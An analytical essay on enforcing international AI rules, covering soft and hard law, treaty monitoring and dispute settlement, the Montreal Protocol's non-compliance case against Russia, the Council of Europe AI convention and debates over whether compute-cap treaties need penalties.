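# Enforcing International AI Rules: Monitoring, Dispute Settlement and Compliance as Soft Law Becomes Hard Law

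## Soft law, hard law and the international AI rules that exist

International rules on artificial intelligence (AI) are commitments that governments, and sometimes companies, make to one another about how they will build and use the technology. Most are voluntary. Since 2019 governments have issued principles, summit declarations and a code of conduct for developers, and have set up two United Nations bodies. A government that ignores any of these breaks no law. The first binding treaty, the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, opened for signature in September 2024, and researchers have drafted stricter treaties that would limit how anyone may train the largest systems.

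Binding rules raise problems that voluntary ones can avoid. Someone has to check whether the parties (the states that have ratified a treaty) are complying, and someone has to settle disputes between them over what the treaty means. Violators probably have to face consequences, though scholars disagree about that. They also disagree about how much monitoring, dispute settlement and enforcement an AI agreement would need, and about whether powerful states would accept it.

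The two kinds of rule are usually called soft law and hard law. Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in their literature survey in *Hard vs. Soft Law*, note that many legal scholars distinguish the two by whether the text is binding. That distinction is right for judges, who must either apply a rule or not, but it hides most of the choices available to people negotiating an agreement.

### Obligation, precision and delegation

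*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) describes those choices by grading a rule on three dimensions. Obligation is how far states have legally bound themselves, so that others may judge their conduct under the general rules of international law. Precision is how unambiguously the text defines the conduct it requires, permits or forbids. Delegation is how much authority states have given third parties, such as a court or an agency, to implement and interpret the rules, settle disputes and possibly write further rules.

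Each dimension varies by degree, and any one can be high while the others are low. Two of the five scholars, Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, mark the levels with symbols: a capital O, P or D for high, a small letter for moderate and a dash for low. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, which has detailed rules and tribunals, is O, P, D. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a Cold War accord on European security that its signatories expressly kept non-binding, is –, P, –. A dash means low rather than zero, so a consultative body in which states bargain still gets a dash for delegation. An organisation that gathers substantial information and monitors conduct gets a d, and a body with real judicial power or independent administrative power gets a D.

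Precise wording matters more in international agreements than in domestic law. American antitrust law forbids conspiracies "in restraint of trade", a vague phrase that courts have made definite case by case. Few international agreements come with courts like that, so the states that a vague rule should restrain mostly interpret it themselves. The parties to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, for example, promise to negotiate "in good faith" towards disarmament, and they have argued for decades about whether the nuclear powers have done so.

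Abbott and colleagues deliberately left off the scale both whether states obey a rule and the rule's depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. A treaty could therefore be rated O, P, D and commit its parties only to what they were already doing. Abbott and colleagues also do not make punishment by a central authority the test of law, since almost no international institution would pass.

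### Binding treaties that are soft

The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer bound its parties, but mostly to general aims, and no institution had independent authority to apply them (O, –, –). Two years later, the Montreal Protocol added detailed rules but still delegated little authority (O, P, –). The 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water has the same profile as the Montreal Protocol.

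Drafters also soften binding texts in less visible ways. Under the UN climate convention, the parties must act on emissions, but only after considering their own development priorities and circumstances. Most arms control agreements repeat a clause from the 1963 test ban that lets a party withdraw if, in its own judgment, "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its "supreme interests". The drafters meant the clause to restrict withdrawal, because without it a state might have claimed a right to leave for any reason. If an AI treaty had the same clause, a state determined to leave would be bound only for about the length of the notice period.

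Scholars classify treaties with high obligation and precision but little delegation slightly differently. Abbott and colleagues place the Montreal Protocol and the US–Soviet arms treaties, which fit this description, towards the hard end of their table. Shaffer and Pollack, using Abbott and Snidal's definition, say soft law begins as soon as obligation, precision or delegation weakens. They care about delegation because, if no outside body can interpret a rule, a state can defend almost any conduct in legal-sounding language with few consequences. Their stricter definition of hard law suits the AI debate better, since the proposals differ most over delegation.

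A recent AI treaty looks like a binding text with soft contents. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Seven more countries, including Iran and Vietnam, signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University (2026). The organisation is to promote cooperation and steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026). That aim seems soft because it would be hard to name an act that violates it.

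### Four functions

The machinery behind a binding rule comes down to four functions.

Monitoring means gathering information on whether parties keep their commitments. It ranges from self-reporting by governments to short-notice inspections. Arms control specialists call it verification when it is strong enough to give one party good reason to be confident that a rival is complying.

Dispute settlement is an agreed procedure for deciding what a rule means or whether someone broke it. Abbott and colleagues rank the options, with plain political bargaining at the bottom, followed by mediation and conciliation. Arbitration that the parties may ignore is next, roughly the system under the old General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade. Binding arbitration and permanent courts rank higher. Examples are the tribunal that the United States and Iran set up for claims against each other and the European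 Court of Justice.

A secretariat is the permanent staff that collects reports, organises inspections and supports the treaty's decision-making bodies. This staff matters because a reporting duty achieves little if nobody reads the reports or follows up on missing ones, and because someone has to employ the inspectors.

Enforcement means penalising a party that violates its commitments. Central enforcement is rare, though the UN Security Council imposed inspections, weapons destruction and compensation on Iraq. More often, an organisation withholds benefits such as loans, technical help or the right to take part, or it authorises its members to retaliate. If a state loses a World Trade Organization dispute and does not comply, the WTO can authorise the winner to retaliate by withdrawing trade concessions of equivalent value, but it cannot fine the loser.

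The first three functions usually involve some delegation. Enforcement does not have to, because states can punish one another without asking a third party. They mostly rely on this when a treaty has no enforcement mechanism of its own.

### What international law provides when a treaty does not

Suppose several states agree to a compute cap, a limit on the computing power anyone may use to train an AI system, but write nothing about inspectors, courts or penalties. If one of them then trains a model above the cap, the others still have three kinds of response.

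States can protest a breach and make a legal claim. A state that breaches an obligation is responsible even if no one can show intent, and it owes reparation for any injury it causes. Abbott and colleagues rank the forms of reparation: restoring the earlier situation, then money for material harm, then an apology for other harm. In their account, only an injured state may complain. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, went further in its 2001 articles on state responsibility, which let any member of a group of states object to the breach of a duty that is owed to the group and protects a shared interest. A cap on compute would probably be such a duty. But an international court can hear the claim only if both sides have accepted its jurisdiction, so in many cases the claim remains a diplomatic note. It is also unclear what restoring the earlier situation would mean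 for an AI model, because a government could delete the model but its engineers would still know how they built it.

Injured states can take countermeasures, which are normally illegal acts that become lawful as a response to another state's breach. An injured state might, for example, stop honouring a trade commitment to the violator. Countermeasures must be proportionate and may not involve force. Under the 2001 articles, the injured state must first call on the violator to comply, must aim to bring it back into compliance, and should choose reversible steps. Unfriendly acts that are already legal, such as cutting foreign aid, are known as retorsion and need no such justification.

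Finally, they can suspend the treaty. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows this after a material breach, meaning a repudiation of the treaty or a violation of a provision essential to its purpose. In a treaty with many parties, the others can suspend or end it by unanimous agreement, and a state specially affected by the breach can suspend it towards the violator alone. If the treaty is of a kind where one party's breach radically changes the position of all the rest, any of them may suspend its own obligations. Disarmament treaties are the standard example, and a compute cap closely resembles them. So if one state exceeds the cap, every other state may lawfully exceed it too. The threat of this may deter a breach, but carrying it out would end the cap.

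All three responses depend on the injured states knowing about the breach, but the default rules provide no way of informing them. Each state also decides for itself whether a breach has occurred, at the risk of being wrong. A small country with little to withhold gains very little from countermeasures against a large one. The four functions would fill these gaps.

When a text is non-binding, even the default remedies are unavailable, except for retorsion (unfriendly but lawful retaliation). Governments can complain that a partner has gone back on its word and impose political consequences, but they have no legal claim to bring.

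### The AI instruments in late 2026

None of the main voluntary instruments on AI has an O. The other letters in the table are judgements, and a reader could reasonably set one or two of them a step higher or lower.

| Instrument | Who makes the commitment | Grade | Machinery | Standing in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles (2019, revised 2024) | Governments | –, –, d | OECD staff track national policies | In use; more than 40 countries endorse them |
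| Summit declarations, Bletchley (2023) to New Delhi (2026) | Governments | –, –, – | None for compliance | New Delhi's, of February 2026, is the latest |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments (2024) | Companies | –, p, – | None | Voluntary, but California law now covers part of the ground |
| G7 Hiroshima reporting framework | Companies | –, p, d | The OECD publishes companies' own reports | Updated in May 2026; missing from the G7 leaders' texts in June |
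| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue (2025) | Nobody: no rules of conduct | –, –, – | Staff support from existing UN resources | First Dialogue held in July 2026; future open for decision in 2027 |

The oldest of these has spread the furthest. It is a set of principles on matters such as transparency, safety and accountability, adopted by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries. Pasqua, in *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance*, counts more than 900 national policies and initiatives, in over 80 countries, that align with the principles. This is weak evidence that the principles influenced them. Shaffer and Pollack, drawing on the legal scholar Kal Raustiala, distinguish compliance, which means only that conduct matches a rule, from effectiveness, which means that the rule caused the conduct. The count would include a transparency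 policy that a government was going to write anyway. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, has a similar text in its 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, which asks governments for periodic reports and attaches no penalty.

The summit declarations are even softer. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union acknowledged that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm and promised to work together on it. Declarations followed in Seoul in 2024, Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026, and the emphasis moved towards access and economic benefit. The United States and Britain declined to sign in Paris. Neither country broke a commitment by doing so, and no treaty body oversees the declarations.

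Companies made the more specific promises. At Seoul, sixteen AI developers undertook to publish safety frameworks that define an intolerable level of risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. This commitment is rated p because an outsider could in principle check whether the companies keep it. But each company sets its own threshold and judges its own model. California's frontier AI law of 2025 has since required the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it, so the state attorney general can now enforce part of the Seoul promise. Nothing comparable has happened at the international level.

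The Hiroshima process comes closest to monitoring. The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, agreed a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in 2023. Under a later reporting framework, companies answer a common set of questions about how they apply the code, and the OECD publishes the answers without verifying them. Political support for the process seems to have weakened. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) records an update to the framework in May 2026, around a meeting of G7 technology ministers. The G7 leaders met at Évian a month later, with AI executives attending, but the leaders' texts did not mention the process.

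The default remedies described above apply between states, but in both company instruments the promises come from developers. If a developer breaks its Seoul promise, its home government has not broken any obligation, so other governments have no state to bring a claim against. For these promises to become international hard law, they would have to be binding, and a state would also have to be legally responsible for each company's compliance.

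Unlike the rest, the two UN bodies set no rules of conduct. The UN General Assembly's founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), created a panel of 40 experts, who serve for three years in a personal capacity, and a Global Dialogue that meets once a year for up to two days. It excluded military AI from the remit of both. The panel issues an annual report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and the Secretary-General is to staff both bodies within existing resources. In September 2027 the General Assembly will review the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement behind the two bodies, and may then decide whether and how they continue.

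The literature review *International AI Institutions* sorts proposals for new bodies into seven models. The first builds scientific consensus, the second builds political consensus and norms, and the fourth enforces standards or restrictions. The panel belongs to the first model and the Dialogue to the second, and neither is tasked with checking what states do. When the panel's co-chairs presented its first report in July 2026, they declined to recommend policies because, according to Tanner and colleagues, they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence.

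The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page lists delegations from 163 countries at the first meeting in Geneva. The next meeting is in New York on 3–4 May 2027. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* picks out these themes from the official summary: the gap between rich and poor countries, skills and infrastructure, human rights, children and cooperation. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes the first co-chairs as finding that governments' views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". Their successors, the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and of South Korea, must now hold talks among governments to agree "common understandings" on priorities before the 2027 review. The Inquirer quotes the representative of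 the United States, home to most of the leading developers, as saying "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" and adding that authoritarian regimes might influence such bodies.

### How soft and hard law affect each other

Soft law sometimes leads to treaties, but not always, so the table does not necessarily show an early stage. Most writers treat soft and hard law either as alternatives, each suited to different problems, or as complements that build on each other. A voluntary text can prepare the ground for a treaty, or voluntary guidance can fill in a treaty's details later. Pasqua finds the first pattern in AI, where expert ethics guidelines of 2019 fed into the EU's AI Act and years of preparatory reports fed into the Council of Europe convention. Soft law can also take the place of hard law. The summit declarations have done so up to now, since no binding text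 covers the same ground among the same states.

Shaffer and Pollack add that governments may use soft law to undercut hard law, or the reverse. A state that dislikes an existing rule can promote a rival text in a forum where it has more support. Their main example is the dispute between the United States and the European Union over genetically modified food. Under the World Trade Organization's food safety rules, a national measure that follows the standards of the Codex Alimentarius Commission, a UN food-standards body, is presumed lawful. Codex standards are voluntary, but once they could decide a trade case, governments bargained over them almost as hard as over treaty text, and the talks lost much of the informality that is supposed to be soft law's advantage. Meanwhile, the European Union backed a separate biosafety protocol with more room for precaution, which made it less certain what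 the binding trade rules allowed.

They expect soft and hard law to reinforce each other when powerful states agree, and to undermine each other when powerful states disagree about who gains and several forums overlap. A state will seek a hard instrument if it is sure of its interests and has enough support; otherwise it will settle for soft law to weaken the rule it dislikes. Smaller states do this too, even when the powerful ones are united.

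AI in 2026 fits the second set of conditions fairly well. China has its new organisation in Shanghai, and the UN has its Dialogue. The United States has Pax Silica, a non-binding partnership on chips, minerals and AI supply chains that had 24 signatories by the end of June. It also signed a statement with 34 other countries supporting a pro-growth approach to AI. For now, these texts require so little that they can hardly conflict. A treaty with inspectors or a court would change that, and a government that wanted to weaken the treaty could turn to one of these existing forums.

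## The view that reporting and assistance are enough

Some scholars think a treaty can work mostly without courts and penalties. They argue that states usually intend to keep the agreements they sign, so when a state falls short, a treaty body should find out why and help it comply. This view is known as the managerial school because it treats violations mainly as problems to manage.

Its founders were Abram Chayes, a Harvard law professor who had been legal adviser to the US State Department, and Antonia Handler Chayes, a former undersecretary of the US Air Force. They set out the argument in *On Compliance* (1993) and expanded it in a book, *The New Sovereignty* (1995).

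### Why states might comply without penalties

International lawyers often repeat the legal scholar Louis Henkin's remark that almost all nations observe almost all of their obligations almost all of the time. Chayes and Chayes do not think anyone has shown this, or easily could. Iraq, for example, invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and it is hard to say how to count that record statistically. Chayes and Chayes consider the rival claim, that states keep treaties only when it suits them, just as untestable. Their managerial case therefore takes the tendency to comply as a working assumption, because they think it is more useful to people who draft and run treaties.

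They do give reasons to find it plausible. Governments don't have time to reconsider every commitment, and once a treaty is in force, officials follow it routinely. Anyone who wants to break it has to persuade the rest of the bureaucracy. States also choose which treaties to join, and they prepare their positions carefully. Nine other agencies and offices cleared the State Department's position for the 1985 ozone convention. Chayes and Chayes suspect that if violations of a treaty are common, the original bargain did not reflect the parties' interests.

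A legal promise also changes how other states react. Without the 1972 treaty limiting anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, the Soviet Union could lawfully have built one, and the United States would have responded with a military or political move. Building the same system in breach of the treaty would have put cooperation between the two countries at risk for years. That risk is a kind of penalty, although no treaty body imposes it.

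The evidence for this is thin. Chayes and Chayes cite the political scientist Robert Keohane's survey of two hundred years of American foreign relations, in which he found only forty theoretically interesting cases where an inconvenient commitment raised a serious question of whether to comply. But the survey covers one country, and high compliance may only mean that states sign treaties that require little of them.

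### Why states fall short

If most states act in good faith, something other than bad faith must explain most violations. Chayes and Chayes offer three explanations, which they treat as defences an accused state could plead.

The text may be ambiguous. The ABM Treaty required early-warning radars to stand on the periphery of the national territory, and the Soviet Union put some of them as far as 400 kilometres from the border, where their compliance was arguable. The United States also exploited unclear wording. When the Reagan administration was testing parts of a space-based missile defence, a special legal unit in the Pentagon checked each test against classified internal rules, which no Soviet lawyer had seen, and found that it complied. More detailed drafting helps, but it also creates new loopholes. A compute cap would probably have the same problem. Negotiators would have to decide,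 for example, whether computing power used to generate training data counts towards the limit, and new training methods would keep raising similar questions.

A state may also be unable to do what it promised. Any government can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, but cutting sulphur emissions is harder because they come from power stations and drivers, so the government has to write and enforce regulations. Rich countries can fail at this too. UN inspectors found that Iraq's nuclear weapons programme had drawn on suppliers in the United States and West Germany, although both governments controlled such exports. Private companies train most of the largest AI models, so a compute cap would resemble the sulphur rules more than the test ban.

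The third explanation is that treaties that aim to change an economy take years to work, so they can look like failures if judged early. Many also start with weak duties and add stronger ones later. For example, the Montreal Protocol followed the vaguer ozone convention and required a 50 per cent cut in chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then common in refrigerators and aerosol cans. By 1990 the parties had agreed to phase them out completely.

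These explanations do not fit every case. The parties to the 1999 Gothenburg Protocol on European air pollution never disagreed about what the text meant, and they had enough time to adjust. Those with more political capacity did not comply better than the others.

### Managing a violation

Each cause of non-compliance has its own remedy. Better dispute settlement procedures address ambiguity, while money and technical help address weak capacity. Transparency should bring national policies closer to the agreed standard over time. Chayes and Chayes doubt that sanctions add much in ordinary cases, because sanctions are expensive, hard to organise and often ineffective.

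The usual form of pressure is what they call jawboning. Other parties ask the state to explain its conduct, then test the explanation and offer help with any real difficulty. A state that runs out of excuses must comply or openly defy the rule, and even powerful states find open defiance uncomfortable.

Their main example is a large radar that the Soviet Union built near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border. The Soviet government said for years that the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the ABM Treaty allowed. The United States kept raising the matter and linked it to progress on future arms agreements. The Soviet government eventually admitted the breach and agreed to eliminate the radar, and the treaty stayed in force throughout.

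Chayes and Chayes conclude that a treaty needs an acceptable level of compliance, which may be well short of perfect. They compare this to a motorway where the average driver goes ten miles an hour over the limit and the police seem content. The acceptable level varies by treaty, and they expect states to be stricter where security is at stake. Even so, the Krasnoyarsk radar did not threaten the basic bargain that neither side would deploy missile defences, so the United States could spend years negotiating over it. By contrast, a state that trained a model far above a compute cap might quickly gain a great deal. How well the managerial approach would work for a cap depends largely on whether a single violation could bring such a gain.

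Several of the other successes that Chayes and Chayes cite also involved threats. Japan accepted a pause in whaling after the United States threatened trade sanctions. It accepted a ban on ivory imports after the United States hinted at sanctions and other governments suggested they would not hold their next conference in Kyoto. Chayes and Chayes accept coercion in egregious cases, so these examples do not contradict their view, but the threats make it hard to tell how much persuasion achieved by itself.

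Their most useful example for AI may be oil pollution treaties, which show how the choice of rule affects compliance. From 1954, these treaties limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, but the results were poor because nobody could measure the discharges. In 1978 governments instead required new tankers to have separate ballast tanks, which keep oil out of the water that ships pump overboard. Port and shipping authorities could easily check for the tanks, and compliance came close to 100 per cent. By the same reasoning, an AI treaty would do better to regulate something inspectors can see, such as chips in a data centre, than something only the developer knows.

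### The Montreal Protocol and Russia

The Montreal Protocol is probably the best example of the managerial approach. Its parties must report every year on the ozone-depleting chemicals they produce and consume. Four years after the signing, only about half had fully reported their CFC consumption. The parties set up an expert group, which found that most non-reporting states were developing countries that could not collect the data without technical help. The parties and the secretariat worked on the problem, with some success.

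In 1990 the parties also adopted a procedure for states that break the rules, at first on an interim basis. It has five steps:

1. Another party complains, the secretariat notices a problem in the data, or a state reports that it cannot comply despite its best efforts.
2. The secretariat collects information, including the state's reply, and sends it to the Implementation Committee, a group of ten parties that the full membership elects.
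3. The committee questions the state and looks for an amicable solution consistent with the protocol. It can gather information inside the country only if the state invites it.
4. The committee reports to the Meeting of the Parties and recommends what to do.
5. The Meeting decides. Its list of possible measures starts with assistance, moves on to cautions and ends with suspending some of the state's rights under the protocol.

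Russia was the procedure's hardest early test. As an industrialised country, it had to stop producing and consuming CFCs, with minor exceptions, by the start of 1996. GEF IEO, the evaluation office of the Global Environment Facility, estimates that in 1992 Russia accounted for about 7 per cent of world consumption of the main ozone-depleting chemicals and 10 per cent of production. Russia was also the main supplier to other former communist countries in the region. In 1995 Russia, which wanted more time, told the other parties that it would probably miss the deadline because of its economic and political upheaval. Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland and Ukraine joined the statement. The committee treated it as a self-report under the first step, which brought the five countries into the procedure.

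The committee then looked at each country separately. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP), whose staff serve as the protocol's secretariat, told the committee that Poland had met all its reporting duties. Poland's representative said the country had joined the statement because it might have difficulties in 1996. Russia's problems were more serious. According to UNEP's record of a later meeting, the secretariat noted that Russia had provided production figures but no precise data on consumption, recycling or exports. The exports mattered because many former Soviet republics had not joined the protocol, and selling them the chemicals would be a further breach. Russia was also arguably behind on its payments to the protocol's fund for developing countries.

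In December 1995 the Meeting of the Parties concluded that Russia would be in breach the following year. It asked for more information and restricted Russian exports of the chemicals. It backed international aid but made the money conditional on satisfactory reporting. Russia objected to the export restrictions, and the other parties adopted the decision anyway. The committee kept questioning Russia's representative over its next few meetings. In a text published by UNEP, it then recommended that the parties record the breach in 1996, acknowledge Russia's considerable efforts and keep the case under review.

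Most of the aid came from the Global Environment Facility, since the protocol's own fund was only for developing countries. According to edie's *Donors commit funds to close Russia's CFC factories*, the facility approved $60 million to help Russian industries that used CFCs switch to other chemicals. Donors also agreed to pay for closing the factories that made CFCs, which by then had almost half of the world's remaining production capacity. Production ended in December 2000, nearly five years late.

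It is hard to say how much of the decline the procedure caused. World Bank figures show Russian consumption falling from 70,000 tonnes in 1990 to under 10,000 in 1998, while production fell from 118,000 tonnes to about 12,000. But by the evaluation office's count, which may use slightly different units, consumption was already below 49,000 tonnes in 1992, three years before the case began. RFE/RL's *Russia* (1997) reported that the economic crisis had helped to halve the country's CFC use, and that the World Bank thought this fall was undercutting the global phase-out. Factories with fewer customers at home had a reason to sell abroad, and smugglers were already bringing Russian CFCs into Western markets. Closing the factories was therefore probably the most valuable thing the aid paid for, since idle plants could have restarted once the economy recovered.

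Victor (1996), in *The Early Operation of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure*, concluded that after six years the procedure had already contributed significantly to the protocol's effectiveness. The parties have remained lenient with states that correct their own mistakes. In 2009 Russia exported 70.2 tonnes of a newer group of ozone-depleting chemicals to a country that had not joined the relevant amendments. In UNEP's *Decision XXIII/27*, the parties found a breach but took no further action because Russia had since tightened its controls.

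The Russian case supports the managerial school only in part. Russia received money and extra time, and the parties never suspended its rights. But they also recorded its breach, limited its exports over its objection and made aid depend on good reporting. The protocol also bans parties from trading the chemicals with states outside it, so Russia would have lost that trade by leaving. This combination might be hard to copy in an AI treaty. The aid gave the other parties leverage because Russia needed it, but the states most able to exceed a compute cap are rich, and losing a grant would matter little to them.

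### The Council of Europe convention

The first binding AI treaty takes the managerial approach with much less money and pressure behind it. The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened the convention for signature in Vilnius. Parties must ensure that activities involving AI systems are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must adopt measures on matters such as transparency, privacy, equality and risk assessment, but they can choose most of the details. Each party must also consider whether some uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban, and it decides for itself which uses those are.

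The rules apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other private companies, a party can either apply the convention's principles and obligations directly or take "other appropriate measures" to address the risks. Each party must declare its choice and may change it at any time. The Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a page kept by the Dutch government, lists three declarations. Norway will apply the obligations directly, Ukraine chose other measures, and the EU will apply the obligations through its existing AI Act. In the EU's case the treaty may therefore have little depth, since the EU had passed that law before it signed.

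A party does not have to apply the convention to AI activities that protect its national security interests, although these must still respect international law and democratic institutions. The convention excludes national defence altogether. It also excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Because of this research exclusion, the convention would rarely cover the training of a new frontier model, which is what a compute cap would regulate.

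Parties to the convention mostly monitor themselves. Each must send a report to the Conference of the Parties, a meeting of their representatives, within two years of joining and periodically after that. The report describes what the party has done to apply the convention to public bodies and private companies. The Conference decides the format, and the Council of Europe's secretariat assists the Conference in its work. The convention does not provide for inspectors or an independent committee to check the reports.

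Closer oversight is done at the national level. Each party must set up or designate at least one body to oversee compliance, and must give it independence, expertise, and adequate powers and resources. A strong national regulator could achieve a lot with these powers and resources. But each government designs and funds the body that is supposed to watch it, and the other parties can do little if that body is weak.

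Parties must try to settle disputes by negotiation or any other peaceful means they choose. The Conference can help them reach a friendly settlement and recommend how to interpret the convention, but it cannot impose a ruling. There is no penalty for breaching the convention, though the Conference may restrict the participation of a state that has lost its Council of Europe membership over serious violations of the organisation's basic principles. A party can leave on three to four months' notice without giving a reason, whereas arms control treaties usually require a withdrawing state to cite extraordinary events. The convention probably rates high on obligation but low on precision and delegation, the same as the 1985 ozone convention.

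Individuals may have better options than the other parties. Each state must give people access to effective remedies when an AI system has violated their human rights, to the extent that its other international obligations require this. Council of Europe members are also bound by the European Convention on Human Rights, so someone who gets no redress in a member state's courts can complain to the European Court of Human Rights, although the court would apply that older treaty.

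None of this applies yet, because the convention is not in force. It needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. The Council of Europe (2026) announced the first, by the European Union, on 15 May 2026. The EU counts towards the five but not the three, because it is not a member state. Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June, according to the Council of Europe, but the Dutch database still showed only one ratification in late October. If four more came during December 2026, including at least three from member states, the convention would enter into force on 1 April 2027. The first national reports would be due within two years of that date.

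The signatories include the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and Israel, none of which has ratified. A Council of Europe leaflet counts all G7 members as signatories, but France, Germany and Italy appear in the database only through the EU. China has not signed and currently cannot, because it took no part in drafting the text. After the convention enters into force, China could join by invitation, which would require the consent of every party.

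Supporters can fairly say that the ozone treaties also began with a vague text. The AI convention's preamble describes it as a framework that later instruments may supplement, and governments do not have to wait for the convention to enter into force before adding them. They signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, a year before the ozone convention took effect. But the protocol set numerical targets, so a secretariat could compare a country's report with its obligation. It later added a fund and a standing committee to deal with states that fell behind. The AI convention has none of these so far. A party that wrote a vague report and stuck to its own reading of the text would face little beyond criticism from the other parties.

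### What soft law can do in the meantime

Wallach, Reuel and Kaspersen, in *Given the Absence of Hard Law, the Roles for Soft Law Functions*, recommend many of the same tools for a different reason. They would prefer a treaty with enforcement powers, but they expect that to take a long time and want governments to build as much as possible without one. Their proposals came from expert workshops in 2023. They use "soft law" broadly, to include insurers' conditions and the ethical standards researchers must meet to publish.

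Their framework has five parts. They think only one, a body with limited powers to enforce global standards, needs a treaty. Without a treaty, a neutral technical organisation could track which standards are gaining acceptance, and others could develop tools for auditing AI systems and certify the systems that meet the standards. The fifth part, which they consider the most important, is a Global AI Observatory.

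The observatory would mostly collect and share information. It would keep a database of serious incidents and a register of the AI systems with the largest social and economic effects. It would also gather data on AI investment and uses, convene working groups, draft model laws and publish an annual report. Governments that cannot test AI systems themselves could look up how a system had performed elsewhere and get help adapting the model laws. Chayes and Chayes would recognise this as help for states with weak capacity. The UN's scientific panel has since taken on the annual report, but it was not set up to run registers or assist national regulators.

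The best reason to build such a body early is that a later treaty could use it. Inspectors would start with agreed reporting formats and several years of records, and governments would already have argued over the definitions. Wallach and colleagues cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the UN adopted in 1948 without legal force, as a soft text that came before a treaty. But the two binding covenants did not follow until 1966, and eighteen years is a very long time in AI.

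An observatory without a treaty would also depend on what companies and governments chose to tell it. Wallach and colleagues suggest confidential channels for whistleblowers, which would help somewhat. They also propose monitoring how much computing power AI systems use, but data centre owners could refuse to share the figures. Certification works best when a buyer or an insurer insists on it. A developer that keeps its most powerful model for internal use has no buyer to satisfy, so it has much less reason to let anyone examine the model.

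## The view that demanding commitments need penalties

An observatory can help governments that want to cooperate, and the managerial school thinks most do. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that states usually keep their treaties, but attribute this to states choosing what they sign. Few governments will spend years negotiating a promise they expect to break, so a good compliance record may mean only that most treaties require very little. If so, a treaty that required a lot, such as a compute cap, might need penalties that easier treaties can do without.

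### Why a good record may mislead

They compare treaties to school orchestras. A school board member wants to know whether budget cuts have harmed music teaching. She goes to fifteen concerts in her own district, where the orchestras now rehearse 75 per cent less, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. She hears few mistakes in either and decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. But her own orchestras may have switched to easier pieces, from Mahler to Haydn. She can't learn much from counting mistakes until she allows for the difficulty of the music.

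A treaty's depth is the equivalent of difficulty. Nobody can observe what states would have done without the treaty, so Downs and colleagues suggest estimating it from either the situation at signing or the earlier trend. The two estimates can differ a lot. If a country's emissions are falling by 2 per cent a year and it signs a treaty to cut them by 10 per cent over five years, the treaty has some depth compared with emissions at signing but almost none compared with the trend.

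Some useful agreements give nobody a reason to cheat. Countries that agree on a procedure for transfers between their banks, for instance, gain nothing by using a different one. Downs (1998) grants in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* that penalties are irrelevant to such agreements. Arms limits and tariff cuts are often closer to a prisoner's dilemma, in which every state does better if all comply than if none do, but each does best by cheating while the others comply. A compute cap would probably fit this description too, at least for a government that saw more advantage than danger in a larger model.

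Cold War arms control gives some support to the idea that states avoid deep commitments. The US–Soviet interim agreement of 1972 froze land-based missile launchers at roughly the number the two sides already had or were building. The treaty they signed in 1979 would have let their stocks of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 per cent. Downs and colleagues also doubt the depth of the Montreal Protocol, the managerial school's best example. They cite the economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler, who concluded that the protocol required CFC cuts that polluters were already prepared to make. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with Russia having to close its factories, although the closures were required by the stricter phase-out that the parties added later.

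The treaties from the end of the Cold War fit the argument less well. One eliminated the two sides' shorter- and intermediate-range missiles in Europe, and another cut the warheads it covered by 40 per cent, yet neither contained enforcement provisions. Downs and colleagues admit that these look like deep agreements without penalties. They reply that the Soviet system was collapsing, so its earlier arms production is a poor guide to what it would have done without a treaty. This reply is weaker for the missile treaty, which dates from 1987, four years before the Soviet Union dissolved. It also shows a weakness in the concept of depth, since anyone can defend the theory against an awkward case by revising the guess about what would have happened without a treaty.

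### The tariff model

To show why depth and penalties should go together, Downs and colleagues model two states that would each set a 100 per cent tariff without a treaty. The treaty commits both to the same cut. In any one period, each state does best by keeping its tariff high while the other complies, so its only reason to comply is to avoid later retaliation. If one state cheats, the other stops complying for a fixed number of periods and both go back to high tariffs.

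How well this threat deters cheating depends on the discount factor, which is the share of its value that a benefit keeps when it arrives one period later. If the factor is set at 0.95, equivalent to an interest rate of about 5 per cent, a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent needs a punishment lasting two periods. Deeper cuts need longer punishments, and even a threat to end cooperation for ever supports a cut of at most 37.19 per cent. Beyond that, a state gains more from one period of cheating than it loses from permanent punishment.

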